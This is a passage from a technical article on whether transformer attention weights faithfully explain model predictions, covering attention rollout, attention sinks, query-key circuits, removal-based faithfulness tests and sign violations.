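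For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.06), so length doesn't systematically cancel the weight. But vectors in one head of the second layer still ranged in length from 0.96 to 12.66. Across BERT, rarer words had longer vectors (0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to the weights (0.06). A grid of weights therefore makes common words look more influential than they are.

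Translation allows a check because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and took the German word with the largest weight, or the longest contribution, as the match for each English word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths, compared with 28.4% for a standard word-alignment program. Both transformer results came from pairing the German word with the English word the model had just received. Pairing it with the word the model was about to produce raised the error rates to 47.7% and 41.4%, so the choice of English word mattered more here than the choice between weights and lengths. Because the test uses human judgement as its standard, it shows that lengths agree better with people's alignments, but doesn't establish that they are more faithful to what the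 model does.

Length is also an incomplete measure, because it ignores direction. If one position contributes the vector (3, 0) and another contributes (−3, 0), both have length 3, but they cancel and the head's output is zero.

### When other weights would do as well

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative weights that left a prediction unchanged. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that such weights must exist for a transformer head once the input is long enough. In the worked example from the first section, weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on the values 10, 20 and 30 gave an output of 14.2. Weights of 0.78, 0.02 and 0.20 give the same output, so every later layer receives the same number even though the second token's weight has dropped from 0.24 to 0.02.

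The proof is essentially a counting argument. With $n$ input tokens, each row has $n$ weights. If value vectors have $d_v$ entries, keeping the output fixed imposes at most $d_v$ equations on those weights, and the rule that they sum to 1 adds one more. When $n$ exceeds $d_v+1$, there are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. Softmax weights are always above zero, so they can change slightly without any becoming negative. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 independent ways to change a row of weights without affecting the head's output.

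Brunner and colleagues suggested subtracting the part of each row that has no effect, and called the rest effective attention. On BERT, it agreed less with the raw weights as texts grew longer, and the large peak on the separators in the middle layers disappeared. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so it can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that is a probability distribution.

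*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof starts from finished weights and ignores the step that computes them. A model can only produce weights that its queries and keys allow, and the range of those weights depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised a similar objection to Jain and Wallace's search. The objection succeeds against the claim that a trained model might just as easily have had the other weights. But it doesn't affect the rest of the result: part of an ordinary row has no effect on the output, and the grid doesn't show which part.

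Small forecasting models may not have this problem. Ten years of quarterly data make only 40 time-step tokens, so the counting argument wouldn't apply to a model with heads of BERT's size.

### Mixing over layers, and attention rollout

From the second layer on, a head averages vectors that already mix information from several input tokens. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token had contributed to each vector inside BERT, on 408 sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens. After the first layer, the token originally at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector there. The median fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, another token had contributed more than the original one.

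The labels on a grid still mean something despite these figures. An equal split among 58 tokens would give each 1.7%, so 10.7% is still a strong link, and Brunner and colleagues could recover the original token from 93% of the last layer's vectors with a simple linear map. But a high weight on the column labelled "rate" also passes on whatever the vector there has collected from the rest of the text.

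Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed to trace the weights back to the input. Their best-known method, attention rollout, averages each layer's grid over its heads and mixes it half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection. It then multiplies the layers together:

$$\tilde A=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1,\qquad \hat A_l=\tfrac12 A_l+\tfrac12 I$$

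The product sums over every path from an input token to a final position, multiplying the weights along each path. A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from each input token to a final position.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that had learned to predict from openings such as "the key to the cabinets" whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For comparison, they blanked out one word at a time and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Raw weights in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this measure, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

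Raw weights in the first layer alone had already reached 0.69, because mixing hasn't happened yet at that point and the columns still refer to words. On this task, rollout improved on the raw weights of the higher layers but added little to what the first layer's raw weights had shown. On DistilBERT, trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, no method correlated well with gradients. The last layer's correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

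### What a causal mask does before any learning

None of those models had a causal mask, but most large language models do. Abnar and Zuidema warned that a causal mask would bias rollout towards the first tokens, and an example with three tokens shows why.

Suppose each token spreads its weight evenly over the positions it may attend to. The first token can attend only to itself. The second gives 1/2 to the first and 1/2 to itself, and the third gives 1/3 to each of the three. In a second layer with the same weights, the third token receives the first token's content directly and also through the other two positions. The first token's total share is

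$$\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{11}{18}\approx 0.61$$

The table shows the third token's shares at different depths. The last row adds residual connections in the way rollout does.

| Model | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Three layers | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

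Nothing in this example is learned, and the tokens have no content. Even so, multiplying the plain attention weights makes the first token look the most important after only two layers. With rollout's residual connections, the third token scores highest after two layers, but the first token leads by 0.45 to 0.30 after three.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that without residual connections the first token's share approaches 1 as layers are added, whatever the text, as long as the model's matrices stay within bounds. Softmax never gives an allowed position a weight of exactly zero, so each layer moves a little more of every later token's share to the first token, which can attend only to itself. The same happens if each token can attend only to a few recent ones, because content from the first token still arrives through the positions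 in between. Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find an answer that was equally likely to be at any position, and the deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly.

With residual connections the pattern changes. In the last row of the table, the middle token has the smallest share. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived this U-shape exactly for any depth. For long texts without residual connections, the influence of a token at fraction $x$ of the way through the text, after $H$ layers, is

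$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}$$

which is flat for one layer and, for more, climbs without limit towards the start of the text. Residual connections add a spike at the last token. Chowdhury compared the full formula with the measured influence of each position in Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, before any training, and found a rank correlation of 0.99. The trained version kept the U-shape and added sharp peaks where one document ended and another began.

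*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout with the measured influence of each position in ten trained language models, averaged over many texts. The error is the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that one would have to shift influence to turn rollout's profile into the measured one. Rollout without residual connections had an error of 0.62, and Abnar and Zuidema's half-and-half version had an error of 0.60. Replacing the one half with the measured strength of the residual connection at each layer reduced the error to 0.09.

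The fixed weight of one half fails because these models have 28 to 80 layers. Halving a token's own content dozens of times leaves almost nothing of it, so the map puts nearly all its weight on the first token, even though the real model preserves far more of each token's content.

The figure of 0.09 only partly supports rollout, because a map can get the average influence of each position about right while containing no information about the words. For five of the ten models, Herasimchyk and colleagues had removed everything that depended on the text from the attention weights, keeping only the mask and a fixed preference for nearby tokens. The result still matched the measured profile, with errors between 0.02 and 0.15. These averages don't show whether the corrected rollout finds the words that mattered in a particular text.

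The evidence on particular texts isn't encouraging, at least for the original version of rollout. *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to a model with a causal mask and found large artefacts near the end of the image part of the input, possibly because of the mask. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which perturbs the model's attention. The comparison comes from the paper that proposed the rival method, but the gap is large. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues more generally that rollout, like other methods based on attention, shows internal routing and doesn't measure a token's influence on the prediction.

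### Attention sinks

In the three-token example, the first token's advantage builds up over layers, even though each layer spreads its weights evenly. Trained language models also have individual heads that give the first token nearly all their weight, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined Llama 3.1, a family of language models from Meta. In a typical prompt, the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, gives almost 80% of its attention to a token that only marks the beginning of the text. Of its 16,128 heads, 78% give this token an average weight above 0.8, compared with 46% of heads in the version with 8 billion parameters.

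One reason is that the weights must sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in another model, Gemma 7B, that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head attends to the beginning-of-text token. In their example, that token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. A weight near 1 on a very short vector adds almost nothing, so the head is in effect switched off, even though the weight would look important on a grid.

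Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a softmax transformer needs an attention sink to solve one simple task. Each sequence has a start token without content, one trigger token, and other tokens with random content. The model must output the average of the content so far at the trigger and zero everywhere else. To compute the average, a head needs value vectors that preserve the content. But at any other position, weight on those tokens would add content to an output that should be zero. Only the start token adds no content, so as the error of a one-layer model approaches zero, its weight on the start token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. In a model with several layers, the weight on the start token must approach 1 in at least one layer at some position.

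Ran-Milo also replaced softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative scores into exact zeros and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. This version solves the task with no weight on the start token, so the sum-to-1 rule is probably the cause of the sink. The proof covers only networks made entirely of attention layers, on an artificial task. It matches Gemma's apostrophe head well, but it can't establish that every sink in a real model has this cause.

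Barbero and colleagues offer a second reason for sinks. Repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions more and more alike, and sinks slow this down. This fits with the first reason, because a head that adds nothing to a vector also mixes in nothing from other positions. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. Without the beginning-of-text token, the change spread much more strongly to the other positions. They also trained small models on contexts of different lengths. Those trained on 128 tokens developed essentially no sinks, while those trained on much longer contexts developed strong ones. All of them predicted text about equally well, so sinks can't be necessary for every good language model, but they do seem to help with long inputs.

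How a model builds its sinks is less settled. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the attention weight on the first token starts low and jumps at around the second layer, along with the length of that token's vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that despite this long vector, the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still gets high attention scores because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

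The causal mask makes every token except the first an average over earlier ones, so the first token's vector stands out statistically before training starts. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) suggests that this is a likely precursor of sinks. Chowdhury calls the geometry of the mask the true origin of sinks, but that seems too strong, because Barbero and colleagues saw no sinks at the start of training, and a model that spreads its weights evenly has none at any depth. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that sinks have no universal mechanism, because other models form them without one or another of the components that produce them in GPT-2.

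Removing the sink from a grid by deleting the first column and rescaling the rest can mislead the reader. If a head gives 0.95 to the sink and 0.04 and 0.01 to two words, the rescaled weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and a head that was almost switched off appears to attend mostly to one word. Some sinks are also outside the first column. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) studied 11 model families and found weaker sinks that form in the middle layers. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found sinks that move from one position to another in diffusion language models, which refine a text over several passes and have no causal mask.

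Removing the sink token from the input can also be misleading. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a special token always in first position. When they removed the token, the model's prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A test that ranks tokens by how much their removal increases error would put this one at the top, although it contains no information about the text. In a forecaster with time-step tokens and a causal mask, the first position is the oldest observation, so a reader could easily mistake a sink there for long memory.

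### What a head matches and what it copies

A more optimistic view is that one can understand a head by looking at more than its weights. Elhage and colleagues, who separated where a head attends from what it copies, call the first part the query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the vectors at the attending position and the attended one, the score (leaving out the scaling) is

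$$s=x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k,\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$$

and the head then adds $W_O W_V x_k$, multiplied by the attention weight, to the attending position.

The two circuits are still large matrices of numbers. To make them readable, Kamath and colleagues first train a separate network that breaks each vector into features, directions that tend to be active for something recognisable, such as the name of an aunt or uncle. If $x_q$ is roughly a sum of features $u_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and $x_k$ a sum of features $v_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

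$$s\approx\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\;u_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j$$

Each term measures how much a pair of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position, raises or lowers the score. The largest terms suggest what the head was matching. The researchers based their account of the "Aunt Sally" example on these terms.

In another of their cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and some heads attend from "yellow" to "banana". If the question says "red" instead, different heads attend from "red" to "banana". The first group attends when the colour fits the object and leads to "Yes", while the second attends when it doesn't fit and leads to "No". Both groups produce a strong link between a colour word and "banana", and we can tell that the links have opposite meanings only from the heads' circuits, not from the attention weights.

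To test this, Kamath and colleagues left the question about yellow unchanged. In the input to the heads' queries, they weakened a feature for yellow and strengthened one for red. The first group of heads stopped attending to "banana", the second group started attending to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, so they may check more generally whether things fit together.

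They also asked the model what year the Second World War ended, giving it three options. An earlier analysis had explained the model's answer, B, by its attention to "B". The new analysis found heads that attend to text where a "correct answer" feature is active, as it was on the text of option B. Suppressing the feature there and adding it to another option changed the answer. It is still not clear how the model identified B as correct, because much of that step lay in the part of the vectors that the features did not capture.

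The method is also limited because it explains scores, while softmax makes each weight depend on the scores of all the other positions too. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions mattered.

### Following one head through many texts

An explanation of what a head did in one prompt may not hold for other prompts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool to check this and used it on several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tool shows the texts in which a head's weights are largest, the features the head matches and copies, and how it responds to new sentences.

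Earlier work had identified one of these heads as helping to track the length of a line of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that the same head also does two unrelated things. When the model splits a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", the head attends from the second to the first. It also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". A label like "the line-width head" was therefore accurate for the texts in the original study but would be wrong for many others.

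When Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the weights they had looked at nor the feature pairs had suggested a cut-off.

Another head attended between places and people in ways that made little sense at first. From "Madrid", it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. The researchers suspected that the head picks out whatever doesn't belong. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one is in another. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

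The query-key circuit explains this. In the residual stream, the vectors of a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the head turns them into queries and keys, the similarity is −0.47, compared with about zero for cities in other countries. The head therefore gives low scores to the cities that belong to the country, which leaves the foreign city with the highest score. A high weight in this head is a sign that the city doesn't belong, rather than a sign of association.

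The pattern was much less clean on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The two words don't explain this weight, but the feature pairs do. They show that the vector at "a" contained information about Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written that information there. The later head was therefore responding to a mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia.

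To test this, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. This is good evidence that the information about Zambia mattered, and it shows the mixing problem in a single case, since the column labelled "a" had very little to do with the word "a". But the mismatch alone doesn't explain the weight of 0.87. With the other 51 African countries they tried, the median weight was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so something about "Ivory Coast" in particular must have raised the weight.

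Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly understand this head. Some of the texts in which it is most active aren't about places, and others mention only places from the same region. Their test sentences also show where the head attends, not how the model's output depends on it.

Luger and colleagues end by discussing the obstacles to a general method. A single head may be the wrong unit to study, as the one with three behaviours suggests. They suspect that one behaviour can also be spread over several heads, so that none of them makes sense alone, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They have also studied only one pair of positions at a time, so they would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B", which a head can follow by giving A a higher score.

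The hardest obstacle may be that some behaviours have no short description even in the right unit. A feature in the feed-forward part is fairly easy to label because it is a single direction, but a head's score can combine many directions at once. For example, one head that helps with multiple-choice questions has a broader role, roughly finding the content that the context has marked as relevant, and the researchers couldn't state its rule precisely enough to test it on new texts. Existing methods that break attention into simple pieces may spread such a behaviour over many features. As a more modest first step, Luger and colleagues would like someone to build three separate heads that each perform one behaviour of a head such as the line-width one, and check that together they reproduce its output.

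## How can one test whether a model depends on what it attends to?

One can test whether a model depends on the positions it attends to by interfering with those positions and measuring how the output changes, as Serrano and Smith did with the single attention layer of their text classifiers. This does not require knowing what each head does. The results are easier to misread in a deep model, because there are more ways to remove something and more reasons why the output might change.

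### Removing the top, the bottom and a random selection

Suppose a classifier reads a 20-word review and gives a probability of 0.90 that the review is negative. The tester chooses which heads and layers to use, ranks the words by attention weight, removes the four highest-ranked words and runs the model again. The tester then goes back to the full review and removes the four lowest-ranked words, and finally does the same with several random sets of four words.

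If removing the four words with the highest attention weights lowers the probability to 0.40, removing four random words lowers it to 0.80, and removing the four with the lowest weights hardly lowers it, then the model depends on the words with high weights. If removing the top four lowers it only to 0.78, the weights are barely better than chance at identifying important words. The random removal is necessary because losing any four words may lower the probability. Removing the bottom four shows whether important words were ranked last.

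Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe the two standard scores. If $f(x)$ is the model's confidence in its original prediction, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\text{ without the top words}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(\text{only the top words})$$

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness (0.50 in the first case above). It also has low sufficiency, because the top words alone should keep the model's confidence high. Researchers usually compute both scores several times, removing a different number of words each time, and average each score.

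Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, ran this kind of test on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by the average attention they received from later positions, set the value vectors of the top or bottom tokens to zero in every layer, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They compared this ranking with three others that also use the value vectors. Raw attention did worst overall, and the best ranking used the attention weight and the value vector's length and direction. All four rankings come from the attention layers and none is random, so the comparison doesn't show whether raw attention does better than a random ranking.

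Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not allow attention sinks to be removed in their main test. When they did allow it, removing the tokens that raw attention ranked highest made the models collapse immediately. They treat this as a failure of attention, because sinks carry no meaning. But a ranking gets a higher comprehensiveness score when removing its top tokens does more damage, so raw attention would score very well on that measure. Testers therefore have to decide in advance whether they are testing for dependence on the text's content or on anything that keeps the model working.

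### Removing an input or removing a weight

Deleting a word removes its content from the whole model, whereas setting its attention weight to zero blocks only one path. The content can still arrive through the residual connection or through other positions that received it in earlier layers.

A tester who zeroes a weight must also decide whether to rescale the remaining ones, and this choice can change whether the output rises or falls. In the worked example from the first section, weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on the values 10, 20 and 30 gave an output of 14.2. Zeroing only the first weight lowers the output to 7.5. If the tester also rescales the other two weights to sum to 1, they become 0.73 and 0.27, and the output rises to 22.7 instead. Serrano and Smith rescaled so that the average would not shrink.

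If deleting an input changes the prediction, the model depends on that input by some route. Zeroing an attention weight tests one particular link, and the model depends on that link if the prediction changes. If the prediction doesn't change, the model may still depend on the input by another route.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of removal on the written reasoning of four language models. Their main method deletes one step at a time, reruns the model and records how much less likely the later steps become. A version that needs less computation sets the step's attention weights to zero in a single layer and passes the result through a shortened network to the output.

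To compare the rankings, they deleted up to 20% of the steps, highest-ranked first, and measured the area under the curve of lost probability. On school mathematics problems, the deletion method scored 231 for one model, and the attention version scored 107 for the same model. Across the four models, the better of two attention versions scored 35% to 51% of what the deletion method did.

Part of that gap arises because the test deletes steps, which favours a method that also deletes steps. The shortened network may also contribute. Even so, the result is a reason not to use a low-compute change to one layer's weights as a substitute for removing the input.

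A tester can also raise attention weights. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small language models. The average weight on these tokens rose by 16 to 24% in the cases they checked. Performance didn't change in two of the models and seemed to get worse in a third. In the fourth, gains and losses roughly cancelled.

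Replacing the words themselves had clearer effects, at least in one model. In OPT-1.3B, replacing the prepositions before a target word with line breaks lowered that word's probability by 0.088 on average. This hurt the prediction more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances, but in LLaMA-3.2-1B it did not do so at any distance.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words contribute through the content of their vectors rather than through the attention they receive. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a model may need the attention it already gives a word without benefiting from more. The increase in attention was also small (from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B), and they confirmed it only for words five tokens away, whereas they found no effect on performance at distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

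### When the damaged input is unfamiliar

The main objection to removal tests is that a text with words missing is unlike anything the model was trained on, so the model's confidence may fall even if the missing words didn't matter. Comparing the result with the removal of random words answers part of this objection, because that also produces a strange input. But the highest-ranked words may be different kinds of words from the random ones, and removing them may make the text stranger.

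Hase and colleagues trace the best-known version of this objection to Hooker and colleagues and consider it incomplete. They point out that, for a single trained model, replacing some words clearly caused the prediction to change. The question is what determined the model's response to the replacement.

One example is a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a special mask token, so the result depends on what the model predicts when the mask is its only input. That token never appeared in training on this task, so the prediction reflects the starting values of the model's parameters and other choices made before training. The importance score therefore largely doesn't reflect what the model learned from data, although people expect it to.

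The choice of what replaces the removed parts of an input can change which explanation scores better. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested classifiers of defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. They removed the parts of each image that an explanation highlighted most and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where a lower score means that confidence fell faster. When they replaced the removed parts with zeros, attention rollout on a transformer scored 0.211, while a gradient-based method on three other models scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they used a blurred version of the image instead, the order reversed. A method that builds its map by masking random parts of the image scored about 0.1 with zeros, better than any of the others.

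Someone can also produce a low score deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) presents methods for improving removal-based scores and shows how easy this is.

One remedy is to retrain the model. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, masked the words that a method ranked as important, retrained the model on the masked texts, and repeated the process. If the ranking is good, performance should fall faster than it does with random masking. Because the retrained model was trained on masked texts, their unfamiliarity no longer explains the fall. But retraining produces a new model, which may learn to use words that the original ignored. The test then measures how much useful information is left in the data, which isn't quite the same as what the original model depended on.

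Hase and colleagues instead prepare the model before testing it. They add a second copy of every text to the training data, keeping a random 5% to 50% of its words. The same model can then perform the task and handle texts with missing words. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, a small loss if someone intends to rely on the explanations. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach and adds a statistical check that the masked texts resemble the model's training data.

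### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this preparation part of the definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful with respect to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement: the change that the explanation predicts must match the change that the intervention produces,

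$$|\Delta\ell-\hat{\Delta}\ell|\le\xi$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the model's score for an output and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change predicted without running the altered model. The second is validity: training must have included such interventions or prepared the model for them explicitly.

For example, an explanation may predict that masking a word will lower the score by 2.0. If the score falls by 1.8 and the tolerance is 0.5, the explanation passes on agreement, but it still fails on validity if the model was never trained on masked words. The researchers' own model, Steerling-8B, is trained to reconstruct texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked, so it has learned to treat a mask as missing information.

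Training with random masks is a good answer to the objection about unfamiliar inputs, but it may not be enough. Removing exactly the words a model relies on most leaves a pattern of gaps that may have been rare in training.

Agreement is also trivial when a word's importance score is itself the measured effect of masking that word. Masking several words together is a harder test. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either is enough for a negative verdict, masking one at a time changes nothing, so both scores are zero. Masking both may reverse the verdict, which the scores would not have predicted.

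An attention weight of 0.67 doesn't by itself imply any particular change in the output when the input it falls on is removed. Without a rule for converting weights into predicted changes, a removal test can check only whether the weights rank the inputs correctly by how much removing each one changes the output.

Applied strictly, the definition would also exclude many of the experiments described so far, because their models were not trained with missing inputs or altered weights. That seems too harsh. If removing the most-attended words changes the output far more than removing other words of the same kind, this is still evidence of dependence, though weaker than the same result from a model trained with missing inputs.

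### When a heavily attended input pushes the other way

An input can strongly affect a prediction by counting against it. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a token with value −1 and 0.4 to a token with value 4. Its output is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, so the token with the most attention lowers the output. Attention weights are never negative, so the grid can't show whether a token raises or lowers the output.

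Cunningham and Muça Cirone's measure does show the sign. If $o_i$ is the output at position $i$ and $\tilde v_j$ the value vector after the output matrix, token $j$ contributes

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2}$$

These contributions sum to 1, as the weights do, but they can be negative, as in the example, where they are −0.6 and 1.6. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 0.708 of the attention on average but contributes only 0.142. Among the other tokens, attention alone accounts for 45% of the variation in contributions, and attention multiplied by the value vector's direction relative to the output accounts for 83%.

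The measure also adds to the previous section's account of sinks. The first token's value vector is short, but it tends to point slightly against those of the other tokens. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank this vector towards zero, the model got steadily worse at predicting text. They suggest that the sink cancels the small contributions that build up from many barely attended tokens. If so, some heads that attend to the sink are not simply switched off.

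A contribution to one layer's output is still not a contribution to the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured the effect on the prediction itself. For each example, they took the input with the largest explanation weight, ignoring its sign, removed it, and recorded the change in confidence:

$$\Delta C=f(x)-f(x\text{ without the top input})$$

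A positive weight implies that the input supports the prediction, so removing that input should lower the model's confidence and make $\Delta C$ positive. If $\Delta C$ is negative, the explanation has the direction of the effect wrong, which is called a violation. Attention weights are always positive, so raw attention produces a violation whenever removing the most attended input makes the model more confident.

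They tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets covering six tasks, from sorting news articles to answering questions about images. To limit the effect of unfamiliar inputs, they averaged the results of three ways of removing an input: deleting it, setting its attention weights to zero, and replacing it with a mask. The table shows the share of violations for raw attention and three variants that multiply it by its gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes as the weight increases.

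| Explanation | Restaurant and shop reviews (Yelp) | News topics (AG News) | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

For four in ten questions about images, the most attended input counted against the model's answer, so reading attention as support can mislead people badly. For example, one review contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the model predicts a negative rating. "Good service" counts against that prediction, but raw attention highlights both phrases as if they supported it.

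Liu and colleagues stress the importance of a sign, and the third row supports them. The last row suggests that the sign is only part of the explanation. A gradient without its sign can't mark any input as opposing the prediction, yet it reduced violations slightly more than the sign did on two datasets and much more on news topics. It must have done so by ranking a different input first. Raw attention therefore can't express opposition, and it also often ranks the wrong input first.

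The success of attention multiplied by its gradient does little to support attention grids, because the gradient supplies information that the grid lacks. The combination's violation rate was also 14 percentage points higher on transformers than on simpler models, where a related method that combines attention and gradients did better. Adding layers increased violations for almost every method.

The usual removal scores did not reveal this problem. On two models that answer questions about images, raw attention scored well on sufficiency despite violations in about 40% of cases. These scores are computed by removing or keeping many inputs at once, which can hide an error in the top one. Liu and colleagues' test has the opposite weakness of covering only one input, and it also counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one.

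### One attention mechanism, two results

The results so far differ between models, datasets and kinds of removal, so it is hard to tell what causes the differences. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) used the same trained model throughout and changed only the kind of input. The model detects fake speech, which may be synthetic or a replayed recording of a real person.

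The model uses WavLM, a large speech network already trained on other data, and 152 acoustic measurements, such as irregularities in the voice and the frequency response of the recording. The measurements form six groups, each of which attends to 13 layers of WavLM, so the attention weights form a 6-by-13 grid. The final decision combines the result of this attention with a plain average of the 13 layers.

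Won removed one layer at a time from the attention step, but left it in the plain average, and measured the rise in the error rate. If attention reflects dependence, removing the most attended layers should raise the error rate the most. For replayed speech it tended to, with a rank correlation of +0.62 ($p$ = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 ($p$ = 0.35), which is no evidence that the weights reflect dependence.

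The grid did not show this difference. Won recomputed it 200 times on random resamples of the recordings. The resulting grids had an average rank correlation of 0.99, and the most attended cell was the same every time. Queries and keys can produce a very regular pattern of weights even if the part of the model that makes the decision depends little on the attention step's output.

Won then removed the entire contribution of the attention step. The error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% on replayed speech but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% on synthetic speech. Because the model did better on synthetic speech without this step, the step's weights are unlikely to show which layers mattered for that task. The same reasoning applies to the 2019 classifiers that did as well with equal weights.

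The study is small, and each correlation is based on only 13 layers. Won trained the model only once, so the grid is known to be stable across new samples of data but not across training runs. Neighbouring layers of WavLM carry similar information, so one can make up for the loss of another. Won acknowledges that the removal may therefore have been too blunt to detect a real relationship for synthetic speech. The removal was also incomplete. Won set the layer's keys to zero, which in the published formula gives a score of zero rather than minus infinity, so the layer still receives some of the weight.

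In their retraining experiments, Madsen, Meade and colleagues compared four importance measures, including attention, on eight datasets and two kinds of model, and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. Jia and colleagues' reversal shows that it also depends on the method of removal. Faithfulness is therefore a property of a particular model on a particular task under a stated intervention, not of attention in general. Even for Won's detector, a successful test on replayed speech would not justify using the same grid to explain a classification of synthetic speech.

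## Do attention weights explain what forecasting models predict?

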